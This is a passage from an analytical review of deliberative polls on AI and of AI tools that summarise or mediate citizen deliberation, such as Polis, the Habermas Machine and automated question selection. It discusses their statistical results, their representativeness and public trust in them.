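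Participants also learned some things outside the briefing. The share who had used a chatbot rose by 7 to 12 points between the surveys, so quite a few seem to have tried one because of the event. That is a sensible way to form an opinion about chatbots, but it means the final survey partly measures how well the chatbots of October 2023 worked.

Averages can hide differences in how groups change their opinions. In Brazil, 18- to 24-year-olds were initially the most supportive of letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user, but their support fell by about 30 points, to a level similar to that of the oldest participants. The gap between Brazilian men and women on making chatbots humanlike grew from 7 points to 14. Arnesen, Tai and Serban, in *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, set out to examine such differences by age, gender, education and income. Many of the subgroups are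 small. Brazil had only about 50 participants under 25, so a few people could account for much of a shift.

### How the question frames the answer

A briefing can be balanced only on the question the organisers chose. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* gives the topic of Taiwan's 2024 Deliberative Poll as "utilizing AI to enhance information integrity". This wording presents AI as a remedy for false information, though AI can also spread false information on a large scale. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes a broader aim for Meta's forum on generative AI that year, which was to understand how ordinary people see AI's drawbacks as well as its benefits.

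The corporate partners of the November 2025 forum on AI agents included Microsoft, PayPal and DoorDash. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists two guiding questions: how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute describes the forum as a chance for the public to say how companies should develop and deploy agents. Participants could reject individual proposals, but the agenda was based on the assumption that agents would exist and be useful. The Snohomish County assembly's one unanimous conclusion was that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution. People rating a list of proposals about how to use AI have no obvious way to reach that conclusion.

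In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's panel on US AI policy considered a law instead of a product. The law was Colorado's act on decision-making algorithms, which covers their use in hiring, health care and housing, and the legal duties of the companies that build and deploy them. A law gives participants more to disagree about because it can be too strict as well as too weak.

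That panel also shows that a state sample can be too small to detect typical effects. It had a national sample of 202 participants and 273 controls, and a separate Colorado sample of 52 participants and 67 controls. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 2.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale, the average change among participants must differ from that among controls by about 0.45 points to be significant nationally, and by about 0.9 points in Colorado. Most of the significant effects in Meta's 2023 panel were between 0.4 and 0.75 points. An effect of that size would usually not reach significance in Colorado, the one state the law covers.

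During the panels on agents and US policy, and a November 2025 event that covered frontier AI, the platform's speaking prompts were failing to appear. Any shifts in opinion at these events therefore came from discussions in which quiet people got less encouragement to speak.

### Opinion mixing

An average rating can rise by one point through very different changes in individual opinion. Suppose Dana, Eli and Farah rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8 before a discussion. Each of them could go up by a point, to 3, 6 and 9, as might happen if the briefing influenced them all in the same way. Or Dana could go up to 6, Eli down to 3 and Farah up to 9, so that Dana now rates the proposal higher than Eli does. The final average and spread are the same in both cases.

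Mohak Goyal, Lodewijk Gelauff and three co-authors call this reordering opinion mixing. In *Beyond Polarization*, they measure it with Kendall's rank correlation, written *τ* (tau), which compares every possible pair of people:

τ = (pairs in the same order before and after − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Three people make three pairs. When everyone moves in parallel, all three pairs keep their order and *τ* is 3/3, or 1. When Dana and Eli change places, two pairs keep their order and one reverses, so *τ* is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. If all three pairs reversed, *τ* would be −1. Many people give identical ratings, so the researchers break ties by adding a tiny random number to each person's answers, using the same number for that person in both surveys. Two people who give the same rating as each other in both surveys therefore never count as having changed places.

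The researchers calculated *τ* for both of Meta's panels. In the 2022 panel, 6,342 participants and 6,101 controls answered 71 questions about safety in the metaverse, including whether software should listen for abusive speech. The 2023 analysis used 44 questions. The last two columns show the share of pairs that changed order, (1 − *τ*)/2.

| Panel | Median *τ*, participants | Median *τ*, controls | Pairs reversed, participants | Pairs reversed, controls |
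|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta 2022 | 0.248 | 0.296 | 37.6% | 35.2% |
| Meta 2023 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 33.7% | 30.8% |

Participants changed order more than controls on 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023. This consistent difference counts against the idea that a panel simply pushes everyone the same way. But the difference was small. About a third of pairs of people reversed order among the controls, who only answered the survey twice, and deliberation reversed roughly two or three more pairs in every hundred. Most of the reordering therefore happens because people's answers are unsteady, at least on subjects as unfamiliar as these.

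The researchers suggest that greater mixing may be a sign of genuine reconsideration, but it could also be a sign of haste, and *τ* alone isn't enough to tell which. Someone who fills in 71 questions carelessly at the end of a long event will change places with others too. Carelessness could also explain why extreme opinions softened slightly more among participants than among controls, because a random answer is usually less extreme. But random answers can't explain why Brazilians, Spaniards and Americans all turned against the secret use of past conversations, so carelessness can't account for all of the change.

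In 2022, participants' opinions became more spread out on 28 of the 71 questions, compared with 2 questions among controls. In 2023, this happened on 4 of 44 questions, compared with 1 among controls. Pressure to agree should make opinions converge, so participants, particularly in 2022, do not appear to have been conforming to the group.

### Reasons or the mood of the room?

Meta's surveys don't match its transcripts closely enough to show which arguments moved people. To study this, Goyal and colleagues used Shaping Our Future, the 2021 panel of young Americans, where each proposal had its own survey question. They used AI models to label 6,232 statements as opposing, neutral or supportive (0, 1 or 2), and to score how much each statement supported its point with examples or anecdotes.

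Group opinion moved towards the views members expressed. When one group's statements were half a point more supportive than another's, its average opinion rose by about 0.8 points more on the 0-to-10 scale. The pattern was weaker but still clear among people who said nothing about the proposal, who made up 28% of a group on average. They can't have persuaded themselves by speaking, so they probably responded to what they heard.

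On its own, this link could also come from people going along with the group. The better evidence that reasons changed opinions is that the link was stronger where speakers gave more examples. A one-point rise in support went with a shift of 1.6, which grew to about 2.1 when the score for examples was one point higher on its five-point scale. Whether a statement was new to the discussion made no clear difference. Explaining an argument well may therefore matter more than adding another one.

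These are correlations, and some participants may have changed their minds while reading the briefing, then said so in the discussion. The labels are also rough. Four people labelled 40 of the statements for support or opposition and all agreed on only 15, though the AI model was at least as close to the consensus as a typical person. More examples do not always mean better reasons, because an anecdote can persuade people without being representative.

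Some of the opinion change in online panels may not require other people. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* describes an experiment in which over 4,000 Americans talked with one of six AI models, either about a topic from an earlier Deliberative Poll or about travel. Opinion changes in the chats on poll topics correlated positively with those in the original polls. The institute treats this kind of match as reassuring about AI's influence. It is less reassuring for people who value panels because citizens reason together, since it suggests that exposure to arguments causes some of the change, whoever supplies them. The correlation doesn't rule out that fellow citizens also matter, especially when they have experiences that no briefing mentions.

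### The online climate poll

The fullest test of opinion change online was a deliberation on climate change, America in One Room: Climate and Energy, held on the Stanford platform in September 2021. NORC recruited 962 participants and 661 controls as separate samples from the same survey panel, rather than randomly assigning volunteers to the two groups. Both groups answered surveys before the event, after it and a year later. The samples differed slightly; for instance, 66% of participants had been to college, compared with 59% of controls.

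Participants' views changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, almost always towards doing more about climate change. To study polarisation, the researchers wanted to select questions using the two conditions from the 2019 event in Dallas. Only nine questions met both, so they kept just the condition about opposite extremes, which 27 questions met. On 22 of these, participants changed significantly compared with controls. The gap between the parties shrank substantially among participants but hardly at all among controls.

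Most of the change came from Republicans, whose support for many climate proposals rose from around 35% to 55% or more. Democrats became more favourable to new nuclear power plants, and most Republicans remained wary of phasing out oil and gas by 2050. Republicans also came to agree more with factual statements about climate change, and people whose belief in climate change or worry about it grew also changed their policy views more. This link was stronger among participants than among controls, which suggests that reasons played a part, even if the materials favoured the Democrats' side. The surveys measured beliefs and policy views at the same time, so it is unclear whether the beliefs changed first.

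In panels on climate change, researchers can check whether participants' beliefs became more accurate by comparing them with well-established facts. There is no comparable body of evidence on whether AI agents will be good for people, so it is harder to tell a more accurate view of AI from one that is only more favourable.

The climate poll also provides rare evidence on lasting effects. In October 2022, shortly before the midterm elections, participants who considered climate important were more likely to want Democrats to control Congress, while in the control group the importance of climate made almost no difference. The researchers repeated the test with crime, which the event had not covered, and found no difference between the groups. A weekend discussing climate seems to have connected people's votes to their views on climate without changing how other issues affected their votes.

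One weakness of this comparison is that people rated the importance of climate after the event. Participants who still cared little about climate after a weekend discussing it were 23% less likely to support Democratic control than similar people in the control group. Deliberation might have pushed them away from the Democrats, or it might have persuaded everyone open to persuasion to care about climate, so that those who still cared little were more firmly Republican. Random assignment would not solve this, because the event changed who ended up in each category.

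In Norway, participants filled in their final survey at the end of the five-hour event, and Meta's 2023 comparison included only one survey afterwards, so neither shows whether new opinions on AI last. These opinions may be less durable than opinions on climate, because the technology changes faster. Someone who decided in 2022 that AI could help with parole had probably never used a chatbot, and might answer differently now even if they remembered the arguments.

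### No in-person arm

None of these panels had an in-person comparison group. Their control groups show the effect of taking part compared with not taking part or, in Norway, with discussing something else. The climate poll, like the Dallas weekend, brought the parties closer together and apparently affected votes a year later, but the two events differed in subject, year and facilitation as well as in whether people met online.

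A trial could combine the Norwegian and Finnish designs by randomly assigning volunteers both to a subject (AI or something else) and to a mode (online or in person). It would have to be large. Suppose one mode moved opinions on AI by 0.3 points more than the other on a 0-to-10 scale. With a standard deviation of 2.5 points, groups of ten and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, researchers would need about 1,600 people discussing AI in each mode to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Meta's 2022 panel had four times that many people online, but for the in-person half of the trial, organisers would have to put up 1,600 people in hotels, eight times as many as the Finnish organisers brought to Helsinki.

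## AI that summarises or mediates what participants say

In the online panels on AI described so far, participants gave their final opinions in a private questionnaire. Other organisers use software to condense what participants write into a single text or a short list. This saves a lot of reading, but some participants' views may be lost. Some of these designs also include no discussion.

| Design | What participants do | What the software does | Do participants talk to one another? |
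|---|---|---|---|
| Statement voting (Polis) | Write short statements and vote on other people's | Groups people who vote alike and finds statements that every group supports | No |
| Drafted group statements (the Habermas Machine) | Write an opinion, rank drafts and criticise the winner | Writes the drafts and predicts how each person would rank them | No |
| Question selection (the Stanford platform) | Discuss in small groups and submit questions | Picks or writes a short list for the experts | Yes |

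### Voting on one another's statements

Polis is an online tool for voting on statements. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used a modified version to collect principles for a chatbot. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and region (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because such people had struggled with the task in a pilot.

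1. The organisers wrote 21 example statements, seven of them based on principles that Anthropic already used.
2. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on at least 30 statements before they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each.
3. Staff removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.
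4. Software divided the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other.
5. Software scored each statement for agreement across the groups. Staff kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing list.
6. Staff merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

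The score in step 5, called group-aware consensus, multiplies the estimated share of each group that agrees:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

If 86% of both groups agree with a statement, it scores 0.74, just above the cut-off of 0.723. If everyone in the larger group agrees but only 60% of the smaller group does, overall support is still about 86%, but the score is 0.60 and the statement fails. The rule therefore protects the smaller group from principles it dislikes, but does much less to help it pass principles that the larger group doesn't want. A statement supported by all of the smaller group and 30% of the larger one scores only 0.30.

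Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their principles, one with the public's list and one with its own. The two lists shared about half of their ideas, but the public put more emphasis on objectivity and access for people with disabilities. The models did equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how closely either model followed its principles.

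The exercise showed that a company can train a model on public input without making it less capable. It is weaker evidence of what people would think after deliberation, because participants could read one another's statements but not reply to them. Staff removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because a written principle could not give the model that ability. In a discussion, the person who proposed it could have learned this and might have suggested something else.

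Selecting principles for agreement also leaves the hardest questions open. Most people want a chatbot to be helpful and most want it to avoid harm, so both principles score well, but the votes do not show what the chatbot should do when the two conflict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

### Drafting a statement the group can accept

The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, gives AI a much larger role. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in the UK (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). A typical group had five members and spent about 15 minutes on each question.

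1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many statements intended to express the group's common ground.
3. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts. Software combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election.
4. Participants rank the drafts they receive, and the winner goes back to the group.
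5. Each person privately writes a criticism of the winning statement.
6. The system drafts and selects new versions based on the criticisms. Participants rank these and then choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

Participants never talk to one another. They learn what the others think only through the statements the model writes.

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each the mediator. The mediators were trained and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The AI's statements were longer (126 words against 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after adjusting for length. A separate set of 155 raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative. Their ratings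 did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

This comparison covers only first drafts, because the human mediators' groups had no round of criticism after which the mediators could revise. The mediators were also ordinary participants, whereas a professional would ask people questions before writing. The closest recent test, *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), has a similar weakness. It found that AI reduced negative emotion better than human mediators did, but the humans were novices and the task was to settle a dispute, not to discuss public policy.

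The evidence that the round of criticism helps is stronger. In three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they saw it last, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the later statements ignored the criticisms. Participants ranked those statements below the ones that used the criticisms.

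Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of members on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60. Scores rose by about 8 points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%.

Agreement did not change among 372 people who read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator. The researchers conclude that mediation does more than expose people to other views. But these people also couldn't reply to one another, so the experiment shows that the Habermas Machine increases agreement more than reading strangers' opinions does, but not how it compares with a conversation.

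It is also debatable whether more agreement is an improvement. In Deliberative Polls, researchers treat growing similarity within a group as a possible sign of social pressure. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an objection by Volpe, who argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation and that Habermas himself did not want discussion organised around reaching consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. That is possible, but the system selects statements for predicted approval, and people may prefer another statement to an accurate account of a bitter disagreement.

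### Did the minority keep its share?

Tessler and colleagues checked whether the Habermas Machine favoured the majority. They used software to place each opinion and statement on a line between the two sides of the question, then calculated how much weight each side had in the statement. The minority made up 29% of a divided group on average. It had 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

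So criticism from the minority did move the text. But a statement's position on a line doesn't show whether it includes the minority's reasons, because a vague statement could land near the middle without mentioning either side's best argument. People's own views also moved towards the majority more often than away from it, with the majority growing in 29–32% of rounds and the minority in 20–26%.

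The Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that runs lotteries for citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people to resemble the UK population, and the researchers repeated the procedure with them. Over three weekly one-hour sessions, support for trying to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers call this a virtual citizens' assembly, but its members heard no experts and drafted no recommendations together. The study therefore does not show whether an ordinary assembly could use the system to write its report.

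### Choosing questions for the experts

Question selection is the only one of the three designs in which participants talk to one another, because it uses AI after the small-group discussion. De and colleagues tested it on 12 sessions from three Deliberative Polls on the Stanford platform. Eight sessions came from a 2023 poll on American political reform, two from Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots and two from its 2024 forum on AI agents, which had participants in Brazil, India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

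Their audit uses an idea from voting theory called justified representation. If participants submit *n* questions and the experts have time for *k*, every group of *n*/*k* similar questions should get one place on the list. The audit looks for groups that should have a place but don't.

1. Software converts every question into a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and uses these to measure how similar any two questions are.
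2. A list serves the author of a question as well as its closest match to that question.
3. For each submitted question, the software sets a minimum level of similarity. It counts the authors for whom that question reaches the minimum and nothing on the list does. It repeats this for every possible minimum and keeps the largest count, *c*.
4. The score is *c* / (*n*/*k*).

A lower score is better, and a score above 1 means the list left out a group large enough to deserve a place. In the first session on political reform, participants submitted 57 questions for 8 places, or about 7 per place. The human moderator's list left out a group of 6 and scored 0.84. The best possible selection of participants' questions left out a group of 3 and scored 0.42.

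De and colleagues used an optimisation program to select questions. They also had GPT-4o write 100 lists of new questions for each session, and drew random lists for comparison.

| Session | Questions and places | Random | Human moderator | Optimised | AI, average | AI, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, first | 293 for 11 | 1.27 | 2.23 | 0.26 | 1.05 | 0.56 |
| Chatbots, second | 272 for 9 | 1.20 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 1.05 | 0.56 |
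| AI agents, first | 164 for 8 | 1.20 | 1.27 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| AI agents, second | 175 for 10 | 1.27 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Political reform, average of eight | 48–65 for 7 or 8 | 1.26 | 1.01 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

Human moderators scored above 1 in six of the 12 sessions and did worse than a random draw in three. In the first session on chatbots, a group of about 60 questions had no good match on the moderator's list, although a group of 27 would have been large enough to deserve a place.

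De and colleagues' claim that AI-written lists consistently outperform human choices holds only for the best of 100 lists. The average AI list did worse than the moderator in two sessions, including one of the four on AI, so an organiser who asks a chatbot for a single list can't count on an improvement. The optimised lists, which consist of questions that participants wrote, beat even the best AI list in all four sessions on AI. GPT-4o is an old model now, so a newer one might close this gap.

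The scores somewhat favour the optimised lists, because the program minimises the same number that the audit reports. Moderators may have had other aims, such as asking questions the experts could answer. The audit also counts questions, not people. More than 1,500 people took part in the forum on chatbots, but its first session contributed only 293 questions, so most participants had no question in the count.

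Similarity scores also don't always reflect a change of tone. In the first session on political reform, the moderator's list included a question about how people could trust proportional representation "to actually vote for the people", and how the public would learn about it. The best AI list covered voter education and preventing corruption, but not whether people could trust the system. It still scored twice as well as the moderator's list. Experts may find the politer questions easier to answer, which is a drawback if participants wanted to challenge the experts.

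### How accurate are AI summaries?

The Habermas Machine gave dissenters slightly more weight than their share of the group, but a large test found that ordinary AI summaries gave them less than their share. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected written opinions from 3,000 Americans on ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Five AI models summarised sets of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and then rated a summary on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether it was suitable for policymakers.

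The researchers used most of these ratings to train a small program to predict how people would judge a summary, then used it to score 18 AI models. The models systematically under-represented minority positions, and the order in which they received the opinions also affected their summaries. The program's scores are rough, since they correlated with people's ratings at only about 0.48. General-purpose AI models matched people's ratings less well, so an organiser should not ask one chatbot to certify another's summary.

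These results can both be right. In a group of five, a single dissenter is 20% of the group and can criticise the draft. Six people with an unusual concern make up only 2% of a set of 300 opinions, and a one-page summary may have no room for them. Nobody in the larger study could send a summary back for correction. Tessler and colleagues suggest that their system could in theory serve hundreds of people, but they tested it on groups of up to five, where an omitted view is most likely to be noticed.

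More recent checks suggest that AI is good at finding topics but less reliable with arguments. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) compares an AI model with research assistants who listed the issues in seven city council meetings. The assistants found 133 issues, and the model found 102 of them, or 77%. Most of the disagreement was over routine items, such as approving payments, so the model found a larger share of the substantive issues. But listing topics is much easier than summarising who wanted what and why.

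*Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) proposes a stricter check and tests it on European Parliament debates. Software maps the reasons for and against each proposal in both the debate and its summary, then compares the two maps. This could catch a summary that correctly reports that members opposed a proposal but gives the wrong reason. *When Models Disagree* (2026) points out that a model can correctly label every public comment on a government proposal as for or against and still group the comments into themes that hide the range of arguments. The paper recommends running several models and having people look closely at where the models disagree.

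Asking participants whether they felt heard is little help in judging whether an AI summary includes their views, because someone can feel heard by the other people in a chat and still be missing from a summary that goes to a government. When Parisi and colleagues had AI summarise live group chats, people rated how far they felt heard at 4.4 out of 5, almost the same as the 4.5 in groups without AI.

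Organisers can select from what participants wrote instead of rewriting it. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) examines this approach. Selection can still leave people out, but it cannot attribute to participants anything they didn't write, and an outsider can check each chosen opinion against the original.

Even an accurate summary would not help if AI had already changed what people submitted. *DOCKET* (2026) compares comments that people and AI models wrote on proposed US regulations. About 60% of the claims in the AI's comments concerned procedure, compared with 16% in people's comments, and only 0.8% of the AI's claims described personal experience. The models wrote whole comments rather than editing people's drafts. But a participant who asked a chatbot to write a contribution might end up with a point about procedure instead of a story about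 losing a job. Iris Marion Young feared that formal discussion would exclude personal stories of this kind.

### Good manners and mismatched conclusions

A discussion can look reasonable without bringing people's conclusions into line with their reasons. *The Deliberative Deficit* tests this on groups made up entirely of AI models, using the Deliberative Reason Index. For each pair of participants, the index compares the correlation between their ratings of the considerations with the correlation between their policy rankings:

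index = 1 − 2 × (average gap between the two correlations)

If every pair has a correlation of 0.6 on considerations and 0.2 on policies, the gap is 0.4 and the index is 0.2. If discussion narrows the gap to 0.1, the index rises to 0.8, even if people still disagree about what to do.

Groups of five AI participants discussed 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, in 1,980 runs. They justified their views and treated one another as respectfully as people do, but their index rose only slightly, and more on practical questions than on ethical ones. They started with about a third of the diversity of views found in human assemblies. Their views spread further apart during discussion, whereas people's usually move closer together.

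This is strong evidence against using AI models as substitutes for participants. It is less relevant to the Habermas Machine, which works from opinions that people wrote. It does suggest a better way to test such systems, which is to measure whether participants' policy preferences fit their reasons better afterwards. The 2024 experiments focused on whether people endorsed a statement and agreed with one another, but a group might agree on a well-written paragraph without their preferences fitting their reasons any better.

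### The case for mediation on a large scale

In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues start from what Fishkin calls a trilemma. Democracies want everyone to count equally, as many people as possible to take part, and participants to think carefully, but it is hard to achieve all three. Elections achieve equality and mass participation with little deliberation, while a Deliberative Poll achieves equality and deliberation but includes only a few hundred people. If a model could find common ground among thousands of written opinions, many more people could take part.

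Enríquez and colleagues argue for AI partly on grounds of cost, and say that running a model of a given quality has become roughly ten times cheaper each year. They accept that summaries often under-represent minorities, but see this as a problem to solve rather than a reason to give up on AI.

Tessler and colleagues also argue that designers can build fairness into the simulated election. The choice of voting rule can change which draft wins. Suppose three of five members prefer draft A, then B, then C, and the other two prefer C, then B, then A. Under a rule that counts everyone equally, A wins, because three of the five prefer it to either alternative. Under a rule that protects the least satisfied member, B wins, because it is nobody's last choice. A mediator in a room makes such choices by instinct. With software, the organiser can publish the rule in advance and outsiders can object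 to it. Outsiders cannot inspect the drafting as easily, because it is hard to tell why a language model included one argument and left out another.

The case for the Habermas Machine is strongest where the alternative is an ordinary survey. Its users give reasons, see a response to them and can object, none of which happens in a multiple-choice poll. The case for using it to replace a panel that already meets is weaker, because participants encounter opposing reasons only after the model has combined them with everyone else's.

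### Losing the practice of disagreement

Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, object that reaching a recommendation faster can defeat the purpose of deliberation. They wrote the paper for DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies. In their view, an assembly also trains its members in skills such as listening, giving reasons, tolerating conflict and reaching a shared judgement, which weaken without use, like muscles. Practitioners told them that when organisers present a model's summary of a discussion to the group as "what you said", they put a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own work.

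They don't reject AI in general. They sort its uses with a test from the scientist David Krakauer, which asks whether people keep an ability after someone takes the tool away. People who train with an abacus get better at arithmetic without one, so the abacus complements their ability. A tool competes with an ability if people get worse at it once the tool is gone. Chwalisz and colleagues place common uses of AI in three categories:

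- **Almost no loss of practice:** transcription, translation, captions and scheduling.
- **Some loss that may be worth accepting:** a first summary that the group then revises, or a filtered list of questions for experts.
- **Loss of the activity itself:** AI that makes sense of the discussion for the group, runs the discussion, or spares people the emotional work of facing someone who disagrees.

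By this account, the design that De and colleagues tested is acceptable because people argue with one another before the software receives their questions. Polis and the Habermas Machine are more questionable, because someone who criticises a draft statement practises reasoning but never has to listen to an angry neighbour or answer on the spot. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* takes a similar view, accepting the statistical results of the 2024 experiments but arguing that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation.

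*Habermolt* (2026) proposes delegating deliberation to AI representatives, because even with an AI mediator, participants must read, write and come back, so human attention still limits how many can take part. Chwalisz and colleagues see this as the worst case, because the people whom the AI represents do not practise deliberation at all.

The objection is plausible, but most of the evidence for it is indirect. Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that few deliberation tools have gone through Krakauer's test, so they have to reason about the likely effects. The studies they cite on AI and weaker critical thinking mostly concern individuals. They also offer the counterexample that calculators may have weakened mental arithmetic while making harder mathematics possible.

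One early experiment suggests that AI could help people practise deliberation. The program Agora lets users draft a policy, see how much support an AI model predicts it would have among 90 interviewees, and listen to clips of those interviewees explaining their views. In *Agora*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 44 students either the full program or a version that showed only the predicted support. Students with the full version reported that their problem-solving improved more and that they weighed alternatives more. An AI judge also rated their policies as clearer and more specific.

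This shows at most that hearing people's reasons is more useful than seeing a number. The students assessed their own progress, nobody tested them afterwards without the program, and the recorded people could not reply. The students competed for a $50 bonus for the highest predicted support, so some may have practised raising the model's prediction rather than persuading people.

How much the lost practice matters depends on what AI mediation replaces. Even a large assembly trains only a few hundred people, so the direct effect on a country's democratic skills is small either way. If a company used the Habermas Machine instead of a customer survey, nobody would lose practice and people might gain a little. If a county used it instead of an assembly like the one in Snohomish, residents would save three weekends. But in Snohomish, Jessica Rhodes and her allies would have had no facilitators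 to argue with, and there might have been no appendix.

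## Whether online and AI-mediated panels count as legitimate

Surveys can measure whether people who weren't on a panel accept its result, but legitimacy depends on whether they have good reason to accept it. People might trust a panel whose sponsor had slanted the briefing without anyone noticing, or reject a fair one because they dislike AI.

### What gives outsiders a reason to accept a result

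Outsiders' reasons for accepting a result mostly concern who took part, how the panel worked and what happened afterwards.

The people affected by a decision should have had a fair chance of being on the panel, and those who took part should resemble those who didn't. The process should give every side a hearing, and outsiders should be able to check that it did. Organisers of an online panel should therefore publish the briefing materials, the experts' names, the rules the software followed and any faults, such as the speaking prompts that were missing for a year on the Stanford platform. The result should also have some influence on a decision, because a panel is mostly publicity if the organiser then does what it had already planned.

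A panel can do well on some of these tests and badly on others. The Swiss assembly on AI published a detailed report on its process, but its organisers had no power to carry out its proposals. A company that runs its own panel can act on the advice within weeks, but it also chooses the questions the panel discusses.

### The AI penalty

In *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) tested how people react when told that AI would help run an online discussion. In February 2025 they surveyed 1,850 German adults from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender, region and education. They wrote descriptions of 12 tasks, such as choosing participants, summarising contributions, checking facts and translating. Each respondent read six of them, three with AI doing the task and three with a human, assigned at random.

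After each description, respondents rated their interest in taking part on a seven-point scale. They also answered five questions about the quality they expected, such as whether the process would be fair and whether they would trust it. The table shows the share of ratings above the midpoint of each scale.

| Measure | Human does the task | AI does the task |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in taking part | 47.4% | 40.0% |
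| Expected quality | 56.9% | 47.5% |

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this drop the AI penalty. It would shrink an organiser's pool of interested people by roughly a sixth. Respondents were especially wary of AI that summarises contributions, maps arguments or combines opinions, the tasks researchers most want it to do. They rated AI about the same as humans for checking facts.

People who worried about AI's risks to society were the most put off. The average rating for interest fell by 0.30 points when AI did the task. The estimated fall was 0.56 points for someone two points above the average on the scale of perceived AI risks, and 0.04 for someone two points below. The fall was smaller among people who saw more benefits in AI, and among those who thought it could develop a personality or a sense of morals. General attitudes to technology made no difference. Of 761 people who had shown no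 interest at least once, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason, and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans.

This pattern could tilt a panel towards people who are comfortable with AI. Suppose half the population worries about AI more than average, and both halves are equally interested in a panel run by humans. A rough calculation from these results suggests that using AI would lower interest to about 37% in the more worried half and 43% in the other. The worried half would then supply 46% of the volunteers instead of 50%. The distortion is small, but on a panel about AI it would affect the opinions that the organisers want to measure. Quotas for age or education would not reliably correct it, but organisers could ask invitees what they think of AI and balance the panel on their answers.

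The real penalty could be larger or smaller. Respondents read descriptions without seeing the AI at work, and people who say they are interested may not attend. In Meta's 2023 forum, only 40% of the interested people who received an invitation turned up. Members of an online survey panel are also used to doing things on a screen, so the experiment may have missed people who would be put off more. Attitudes to AI differ between countries and may have changed since early 2025.

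The penalty doesn't necessarily conflict with the Habermas Machine experiments, in which people preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, because those people had already agreed to take part. As Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out, a study of participants can't show how many others would have stayed away after hearing that AI was involved. Participants could therefore be satisfied even though the panel is unrepresentative.

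### Which features of a panel raise trust

Organisers tend to assume that the public will trust a panel more if it knows how carefully they ran it. Himmelroos, Jäske and Setälä (2025), in *Public trust in advisory mini-publics*, tested this using a real panel, a citizens' jury of 33 people that met online for three days in April 2021 to discuss Finnish climate policy. They surveyed 2,992 Finns, most of whom read a description of the jury. The researchers randomly varied whether the description included each of four things:

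- University researchers had organised the jury for the environment ministry.
- The members represented the population as well as possible by age, gender, education and place of living.
- The members had studied balanced information and questioned seven experts.
- The jury had made a particular recommendation, which respondents could read along with its reasons.

Respondents then answered six questions about citizens' juries, and the researchers combined the answers into a trust score from 0 to 10. Only the recommendation raised the score, from about 5.2 to 5.6. Describing how well the members represented the population made people more likely to think a jury could reflect diverse viewpoints and influence political decisions, but it did not significantly change the score.

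The paper calls the effect of the recommendation very large and says it accounts for over half of the variation in trust, but its results table implies less than 1%. The higher figure seems to be the recommendation's share of the small amount of variation that all the treatments together explained.

People may also have trusted the jury more because they liked what it recommended. The excerpt supported lower taxes on climate-friendly food and opposed artificially raising the price of any food, positions few people would object to. A recommendation to make petrol more expensive might have lowered trust. Still, the experiment suggests that outsiders respond most to a jury's recommendations, which an organiser leaves out if it publishes only a description of its careful lottery.

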